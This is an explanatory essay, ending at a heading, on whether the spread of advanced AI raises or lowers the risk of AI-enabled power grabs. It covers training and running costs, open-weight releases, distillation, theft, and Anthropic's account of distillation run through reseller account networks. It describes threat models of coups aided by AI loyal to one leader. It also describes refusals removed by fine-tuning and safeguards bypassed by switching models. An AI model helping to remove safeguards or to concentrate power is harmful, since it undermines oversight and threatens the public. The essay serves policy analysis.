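# Does the spread of advanced AI to more states, firms and factions lower or raise the risk of power grabs?

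## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) first, and then it spreads. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, rivals imitate the models that stay private, and the cost of building a model of a given quality falls each year. People who study AI and political power disagree about whether this spread raises or lowers the risk of a power grab, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a government or another powerful institution.

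Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 illustrates the disagreement. On July 27, 2026, the Beijing start-up published the files of this language model, which developers anywhere may download, run and adapt. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says that on Moonshot's own tests it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two American models that outsiders can use but cannot download. By late November, Moonshot had released a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same form, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

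Now suppose that the government of a mid-sized state, with no AI company of any note, copies the Kimi K3 files onto its own machines. It has something close to what only a handful of companies had some months earlier. (The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put downloadable models less than a year behind the leading private ones.)

Governments are already doing weaker versions of this hypothetical case. By mid-2026 there were 184 government-backed projects for national self-reliance in AI across 67 countries, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a tally by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Most of the projects that build a model and disclose what they built it on adapted a foreign model that anyone can download. The states that train their own from scratch end up far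 behind, and about two-thirds of their models are less than a fortieth the size of Kimi K3.

The download could lower or raise the risk of a power grab. One more government can now study what the leading companies and the great powers are able to do, and prepare against it. But that government also has a tool that its own leader might turn on the courts, the opposition or the army. It is hard to work out which effect matters more.

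### Weights, training and compute

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Training sets the weights by having an algorithm adjust them repeatedly as the model processes vast amounts of text and other data, until the model predicts text well. Running the model means giving it a request and calculating an answer without changing the weights. Both training and running a model use compute, which means computational work and, loosely, the chips that do it.

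The developer pays for training before the model does anything useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute to train in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Anyone who downloads a finished model does not have to pay for its training.

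The government in the example still needs chips to run the model. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip holds in memory, so running even one copy takes racks of chips. Running thousands of copies at once takes many more. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand had outgrown its machines. A state that has the weights but few chips can use the model as a capable adviser in some of its offices, but cannot use it to replace its civil service.

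Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, distinguish them from open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send in requests, so the developer can monitor the requests, refuse some of them, or cut customers off. The developer permanently loses that control by publishing the weights, since anyone who downloads the file can copy it, run it at home and keep it forever, as Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to remove any refusals the developer built in. Capabilities can also spread without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's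 outputs so that it picks up some of the stronger one's abilities.

People who download a model's weights can use the model, but they lack the means to improve on it as a leading laboratory would. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats this as the main difference between the present situation and the one that early critics of open AI feared. Sharma sees the same gap as a form of dependence, since a country that relies on downloaded models has to wait for someone else to release the next one.

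The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given date, and it keeps advancing. The public frontier includes only released models, and it trails the overall frontier because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A follower's lag is the time since the overall frontier first reached the follower's current level.

### Why a model bears on power at all

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce wealth, and that all of these people can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, and that anyone in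 charge of an undertaking that size has to convince the workforce that its purpose is at least tolerable. AI that could do the work would remove that need. It would also weaken a government's material interest in its citizens, since tax revenue would no longer depend on happy and healthy people, and strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers. Forethought traces several routes from this reduced dependence on people to a coup, including AI systems loyal to one leader.

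All of this depends on how capable AI becomes. 80,000 Hours grants that AI's abilities may level off, or that ordinary law and regulation may be enough to contain them. Much of the argument therefore concerns the later stages of AI development, when AI does most AI research and most office work, and then much physical and military work. Forethought assumes in its scenarios that AI systems surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and cyberattack, and that robots can stand in for soldiers. No president could replace an army with Kimi K3, but the worry is that one could do so with a model downloaded several generations later.

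In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Under their definition, power concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The last condition excludes a junta that falls after six months, as well as a party that wins a landslide but still faces judges and another election.

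Power concentration is the outcome in which a small group gains lasting control over a country, or the world, that others can no longer check. 80,000 Hours uses the term more narrowly, for a world in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future, and treats the capture of one government as a possible step towards that. The broader definition is more useful here because wide access to AI could conceivably make it harder for anyone to dominate the world but easier for a ruler to become impossible to remove at home. The narrower definition would miss the second effect.

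A would-be concentrator is a person or group that would use AI to gain such control if it could. The term includes people who have no plot under way and may never form one. Forethought suggests that leaders might only contemplate seizing power once they see a clear opportunity. So the number of people trying today is a poor guide to how many would try with better tools.

A mid-tier actor is a smaller state, a firm, or a faction within a state that can obtain and run advanced AI but does not develop frontier models. The government in the example is one. Others could include a mining company with its own data centre, or an intelligence service running an AI project that its country's parliament doesn't know about. Most mid-tier actors presumably don't want to seize power, and some of the people who might try are outside this group. Forethought worries most about the heads of leading AI projects,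 heads of state and senior military officers.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument about spreading AI slides between questions that can have different answers:

- Does capability spread? This asks whether more actors can do, at a later date, what only a few could do before.
- Does the lead shrink or grow? This asks how far the best-equipped actors are ahead of the rest at each moment.
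- Does spreading capability lower or raise the risk of power concentration?

The first two are separate questions, because leaders can keep their advantage even as everybody gets the technology. Pilz and colleagues show why by imagining three developers, with large, medium and small budgets, and an ability, "Capability X", that none of them has at the start. The large developer reaches it first. The others reach it later, as costs fall, but by then the large developer has moved on to something better.

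Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score of each developer's best model doubles every year and that Capability X requires a score of 8.

| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| After one year | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| After two years | 32 | 16 | 8 |

A capability can spread to more developers while the leader's advantage grows. At the start, only one developer has Capability X, and two years later all three do. If X is the ability to break into a poorly defended computer network, three times as many developers can now do it. Over the same period, the gap between the largest developer and the smallest has grown from 6 points to 24.

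The table also shows that a "lead" can be measured in time or in points. The small developer is always exactly two years behind, but the gap in points has quadrupled. Two people could look at the same three rows and disagree about whether the followers are keeping pace or falling hopelessly behind. Neither measure shows how much the gap matters to someone who wants power. A ruler who wants software to read citizens' messages needs a model that reads well enough, and it hardly matters that a better one exists abroad, but a ruler who wants to break into a rival's military networks has to get past whatever the rival uses to defend them.

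Settling the other two questions therefore doesn't settle the question about risk. Even if capability spread evenly and every lead vanished, we still wouldn't know whether a hundred equally capable governments and companies would restrain one another or would each add a chance for something to go wrong.

### Three views of what the spread does

The dilution view is that spreading AI capability lowers the risk of power concentration. Forethought gives the basic reason: if everyone had the abilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because actors could keep each other in check. The London think tank Chatham House goes further, arguing that decentralising access to AI is the only way to mitigate the danger. A related commercial argument appears in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its more than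 270 signatories, many of them sellers of chips, cloud services or AI products, say that open weights keep the gains of AI out of "a few hands".

The multiplication view is that the spread raises the risk, because it gives more actors who want to concentrate power the means to try. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for taking a world of many AI powers more seriously, but lists a continuous risk that some actor will attempt a takeover among the standard fears about such a world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that open models reduce concentration in the AI industry, but that their developers cannot control who gets them, so hostile states and malicious groups can obtain them too.

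People who hold the widening-lead view expect the leaders to keep pulling ahead, so that what everyone else has matters little. They usually point to automated research. 80,000 Hours describes the possibility that the first project whose AI can do the work of AI researchers might improve its models so fast that competitors never close the gap. The mid-sized state would still have the model it downloaded, but its fate would depend mostly on whoever controls the leading project.

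## How falling costs help small developers and large ones at once

AI of any given quality gets cheaper every year. Both people who expect AI to spread and people who expect the leaders to pull away often cite this fact. Pilz and colleagues use a small formal model to work out its consequences. They first consider only developers who train their own AI, leaving out downloads and imitation.

### From dollars to performance

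A developer turns money into a trained AI model in two steps. It spends dollars on chips or rented machines, which gives it a certain number of arithmetic operations. It then uses an algorithm, in the broad sense of the AI's design and the recipe for training it, to turn those operations into performance. In symbols:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

- i is the developer's spending on computation for training, in dollars.
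- f_h is hardware price performance, which converts dollars into operations.
- f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which converts operations into performance.
- p is the performance of the finished AI.

Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, which is what the AI can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance rises smoothly with more training, but a capability may appear suddenly.

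Training an AI to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed for a fixed accuracy at recognising images halved about every nine months because algorithms improved. Together, these trends imply that training costs fall about 3.6-fold a year, or just over 160-fold in four years. Actual prices fit this fairly well. The cost of training an AI to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell 200-fold in four years, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

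Suppose that reaching some level of performance costs $100 million today. Next year, $100 million will buy a higher level, because both conversions will have improved. Falling costs thus let each developer reach higher performance on its existing budget, which is the performance effect. The same fall in costs means that the original level will cost less than $100 million, so more actors will be able to reach it, which is the access effect.

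The access effect follows from the performance effect as long as more spending buys better AI. On a graph of performance against spending, an improvement raises the whole curve. Any given level of performance then costs less to reach, and a fixed budget buys more performance. A cheaper way to train AI that lets newcomers in therefore also lets the leader get better AI for its money, unless nothing better is possible.

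### Three investors and one capability

The three developers in the earlier table come from this model. The large one spends heavily to advance the frontier. The medium one, which Pilz and colleagues call a secondary actor, might be a big company that adds AI tools to its products and does not aim to lead. The small one is an individual, an academic group or a volunteer project. They reach Capability X in that order, one round of improvement apart.

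How long followers wait depends on their budgets and on how fast costs fall. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, a developer with one r-th of the leader's budget reaches Capability X log r / log g years after the leader. If costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 1.8 years, and one with a hundredth waits about 3.6 years.

During those 1.8 years, though, the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data) that the leader can buy with the same budget grows tenfold. When the follower reaches Capability X, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute, as it did at the start. Whether that advantage continues to produce noticeably better performance depends on how performance scales with effective compute in the long run.

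The waiting period matters for power grabs because the large investor may have a temporary monopoly on Capability X if it arrives suddenly. Anyone who controls that investor's AI can then use X against people who have nothing similar, and a year or two may be enough time to carry out a coup.

All of this assumes fixed budgets, but budgets are growing. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4 in 2023, some twenty times what it had spent on GPT-3 three years earlier. Anthropic's compute spending is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. This growth means that the leader will have advanced further by the time followers reach Capability X. It doesn't delay the followers, because their wait depends on their own budgets and the falling cost.

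### When a better model stops helping

Pilz and colleagues name several conditions that change this pattern. One is a performance ceiling, beyond which improvement is impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a developer that spends heavily on a better one gains almost nothing. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up.

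Some tools of political control probably reach a point where further improvement adds little. Pilz and colleagues mention face recognition, which has achieved error rates as low as one in a thousand on one test. A police force that wants to identify people at a demonstration would gain little from an even better system, so a poor government can eventually match a rich one on this task. A rich government with more chips may still be able to run more copies of the system, or faster ones.

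In zero-sum competition, the leader has a positional advantage, which depends on being better than a rival, however small the margin. A trading firm with slightly faster software can take most of the profit, and a lawyer needs only to defeat the other side's argument. Even when performance is near its ceiling, the last half per cent can decide who wins. Breaking into a well-defended network looks more like these contests than like reading digits.

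Leaders can also keep their position after their technical advantage has gone. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects and give commercial examples: a company builds its AI into products that customers find hard to leave, or uses early profits to reach a scale that rivals can't match. Similarly, a political faction that uses an eighteen-month lead to take over the security services doesn't need to stay ahead afterwards. The access effect would then bring the same AI to its opponents too late to prevent the takeover, so the eventual spread of a capability is weak reassurance about what people do with it first.

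### The cost of running a model

The costs discussed so far are for training. Many mid-tier actors download a model or pay for access to someone else's, so they care about the cost of running it, which determines how much work they can get from it.

Running costs have fallen much faster than the training costs above. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report, which found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices, 100 million answers would have cost a ministry $30 million with o3 and about $40,000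 with Luna.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye find that the price drops 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else sells, until competition brings the price down. The newest abilities, which presumably worry people most, therefore also fall in price fastest. The exact rate is less certain. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in ordinary use, and the rate was only 7–10-fold on games but 16–19-fold on mathematics.

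*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that prices fell more slowly, by 5–10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. It looks only at open-weight models to exclude changes in profit margins. Any company with the hardware can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, the paper estimates that better algorithms cut running costs about threefold a year. The rest of the decline came from hardware and from companies accepting thinner margins. Buyers benefit from a price cut whatever its cause, but companies can't keep cutting their margins forever.

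The same paper reports that while any fixed level of performance got cheaper, the cost of running the best models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models grew and generated more text while working through a problem. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran one version of o3 on a difficult set of puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question. A government can therefore get last year's quality for a small fraction of last year's price, but it has to pay more each year if it wants the best.

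The leading companies also benefit directly from cheap AI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten these companies less than they seem to, because the companies' own models keep getting cheaper at every level of performance. OpenAI, for example, undercut its own o3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Customers who would otherwise have downloaded an open model may stay with a cheap closed one. This could matter a good deal for the risk of power grabs, because the developer of a closed model can still refuse a request or cut off the customer.

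Nobody can do that to a model on a private machine. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it concerns models that fit on one card, while Kimi K3 has nearly ninety times as many weights as EXAONE 4.0.

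A person with a gaming card can therefore get good answers, but only in one or a few conversations at a time. That might be enough to plan something or write malicious software, but replacing a civil service would still take a data centre.

### Do better algorithms help everyone equally?

Pilz and colleagues first assume that all developers have equal access to improvements, then drop the assumption. Leading companies hire many of the best researchers and often find new methods first. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which probably gives their internal teams cheaper computation than outsiders can buy.

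Publication would fix the secrecy, but it wouldn't help much if the methods work better for developers with more chips. There is some evidence that they do. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind that estimate and couldn't account for most of the gain on small models.

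Researchers took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones, measuring each time how much more computation it took to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM. Generous estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76.

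So they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A second improvement also grew with scale. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this reduced the computation needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. The estimated total gain in efficiency is 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

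Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the small scale of 10^16 operations, better algorithms have given a total gain of perhaps 20-fold. Ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would give 32-fold. Small developers may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from advances in AI research.

In the equation, f_a improves at every budget but more at large ones, so the curve rises and steepens. The access and performance effects both still occur, but the small developer gets a smaller share of the performance effect. Suppose one developer has 1,000 times as much compute as another, and a new method makes the smaller one 20 times more efficient and the larger one 3,360 times more efficient. The larger developer's advantage in effective compute grows from 1,000 times to 168,000 times, even though neither has spent more.

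That last number is uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the researchers fitted their trend from 10^16 operations upwards, whereas the 2023 budgets were about a million times larger. When a trend is extended that far, a small error in its slope makes a big difference. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before most of the work on models that reason at length.

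It also matters who counts as small. A gaming card can perform 10^16 operations in minutes, while GPT-4's training took more than 10^25. A state or company with its own data centre is far above the bottom of that range and gets most of the Transformer's benefit. The smaller benefit at low scale therefore disadvantages hobbyists who train their own models much more than a mid-sized state. Gundlach and colleagues also found that a modern Transformer's advantage over an early one hardly changed with scale. The post-2017 refinements they tested therefore seem to have helped large and small developers who already use Transformers in about the same proportion.

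### Could a small developer find the next Transformer?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes related experiments by a University of Chicago team. The team distinguished compute-independent improvements, which help at small scale and keep helping as models grow, from compute-dependent ones, which do little or even hurt until the developer has a lot of computation. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is compute-dependent. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

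On a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, three compute-independent improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson compares this with a saving of 10–50-fold or more from the Transformer at large scale. The comparison is somewhat indirect, because the larger figure comes from earlier literature and the team never trained models at several scales to test its own classification. It is still consistent with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which did vary the scale.

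If the biggest improvements look unpromising on small machines, developers with small machines will struggle to discover them. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few projects can afford a frontier training run. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. That seems right, but plenty of governments and firms can get hundreds of chips.

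DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls, used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. Meta used 31 million, on more powerful chips, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit from them, even though it used less than a tenth of Meta's chip-hours.

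*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of scale dependence. Let T be a developer's training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. When A improves from 5 to 8, a developer with a T of 10 goes from 50 to 80. A developer with a T of 3 stays at 9, because it lacks the compute to use even the old algorithms fully. In this model, better algorithms would not help the small developer until it bought more chips.

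The same paper raises another possible explanation for the historical pattern. Because computing budgets were growing, researchers may have looked for algorithms that would work on next year's machines, and so produced ones that favour large budgets. If so, the advantage of large developers partly reflects what the field chose to work on, and it could weaken if budgets stopped growing and researchers tried to get more out of small ones.

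## How open weights and distillation pass capability on, and what can stop them

Falling costs help anyone who trains AI from scratch, but most mid-tier actors will never do that. They can download a finished model instead. A company with some chips can also train its own model on the answers of a better one. Both routes depend on leading developers publishing good weights or selling access to a model worth imitating, so companies and governments have a chance to close them.

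### What a downloader gets and still needs

On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the whole model takes up 816 gigabytes, so it fits in their combined memory. The speed of that memory limits the pair to at most a few dozen tokens a second in a single conversation, which is faster than people read.

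The owner of those two computers can run the model offline, where the developer can't monitor its use or refuse requests. Honest users sometimes need this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. A faction in a security service would have the same privacy if it wanted help deciding which judges to arrest first.

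Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because a downloaded model runs without the filters a company puts on its own service. But Meta also recommends software for fine-tuning the model, which a user could use to undo that training. Meta cannot recall downloaded copies if that happens.

Meta can still restrict use through its licence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explains in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) that DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 come with permissive licences that allow almost any use, while Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Meta also makes users accept a list of forbidden uses. Courts have barely tested these terms, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). A licence may well restrain a company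 with assets in California, but it is unlikely to deter a general who plans to dissolve parliament, because he is already risking more serious legal consequences.

People who have a model's weights may still struggle to use it well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models. About 27% named the cost of computing, 24% maintenance, 23% the difficulty of hosting the model and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools.

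The people in this survey build software, mostly in the open. A government can hire such people or order its own staff to learn, so these obstacles probably delay it by months rather than stop it. A small group that has to work in secret is in a worse position, because every engineer it recruits might expose it.

People who download an open model and hope to build the next one would have to work out much of the method on their own. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

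### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Some followers want to build their own models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined.

Such a developer could try to catch up in three ways:

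- It could find better algorithms and data faster than the leaders do.
- It could copy the leaders' innovations.
- It could use the leaders' models to train its own.

A smaller developer could take the lead only with better inventions of its own. Each method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

Epoch AI doubts that small developers will innovate more than large ones. A shortage of compute pushes small developers to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, not on final training runs, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

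Copying is a more promising way to catch up. Researchers talk, change jobs and read each other's papers, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

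Epoch AI doesn't think copying can reliably produce the tenfold saving this suggests. A developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what works. Leading developers can copy too, since they read the papers that open developers publish and hire researchers away from smaller laboratories.

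Theft is a less reciprocal way for capability to spread. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges, a decision the government is appealing, and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him. One was a start-up he had founded, which the department said he had claimed could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

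Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the model itself, while someone who steals secrets about infrastructure still has to buy chips and build the infrastructure. The thief would get everything that a person downloading an open model gets, without any extra safety training for open release, and perhaps before the public knew the model existed. This would be the best route for someone trying to concentrate power, because it involves almost no lag.

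### How distillation works

The remaining method is distillation. Suppose a developer wants its own model (the student) to get better at fixing software and can buy access to a stronger model (the teacher).

1. The developer collects thousands of broken programs, or asks the teacher to invent some.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
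3. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the repaired programs to see if they work.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, in the same way that it first trained the student to predict ordinary text.

The student's developer gets a large supply of worked examples from the teacher without seeing its weights. Commissioning those examples from people would have been extremely expensive. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to produce answers that earn high grades.

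DeepSeek published a clear test of distillation, in which it used answers from R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI reports the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
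| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The two largest students come fairly close to R1. The smallest still solves 84% of the MATH problems, but it has learned little that helps on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. A small model seems to learn a narrow skill much more easily than a wide range of knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

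To reach the same scores by ordinary training instead of distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much compute on GPQA Diamond and at least hundreds of times as much on MATH. Epoch AI finds that difference suspicious because it makes the estimate of compute saved depend heavily on the choice of test. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use.

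The savings are smaller when models are compared on a broader range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models from which OpenAI distilled them, but people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Neither comparison measures compute directly. Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

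Distillation can save much more for someone who needs only one narrow ability. This is worrying if a secret police force wants to sort intercepted messages, since a small student model might do that nearly as well as its teacher. Distillation helps less for a ruler who wants to replace many kinds of officials, because that takes a broad range of abilities.

Distillation doesn't take much data, either. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's model Claude.

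### Anthropic's accusation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against a rubric. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic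 released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, such as network addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff, and in some cases from other companies that saw the same activity. Anthropic competes with all three developers and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Still, its account is specific, and others have since made similar accusations. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded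 accusations and smears*.

In its reply to the accusation about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). The Next Web points out that China's response to the September advisory didn't address the allegations about particular companies. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the White House, and said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

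If the accusations are true, it is still unclear how much the companies gained. Epoch AI's estimate of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax is roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced a little over a billion tokens, about a quarter of what it takes to distil R1. That might have improved a few skills, but it can't explain DeepSeek's success. MiniMax's much larger total could have made a real difference. However, these figures cover only what Anthropic detected, and a company could also have distilled other models.

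Distillation may also be getting less useful. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures at tasks. A developer can't get that experience from a teacher model, and producing it takes compute and a large stock of practice tasks. But Anthropic's account suggests that a teacher still helps somewhat. The companies also used Claude to grade answers, and distillers can have a stronger model write the practice tasks.

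### A few companies decide what is open

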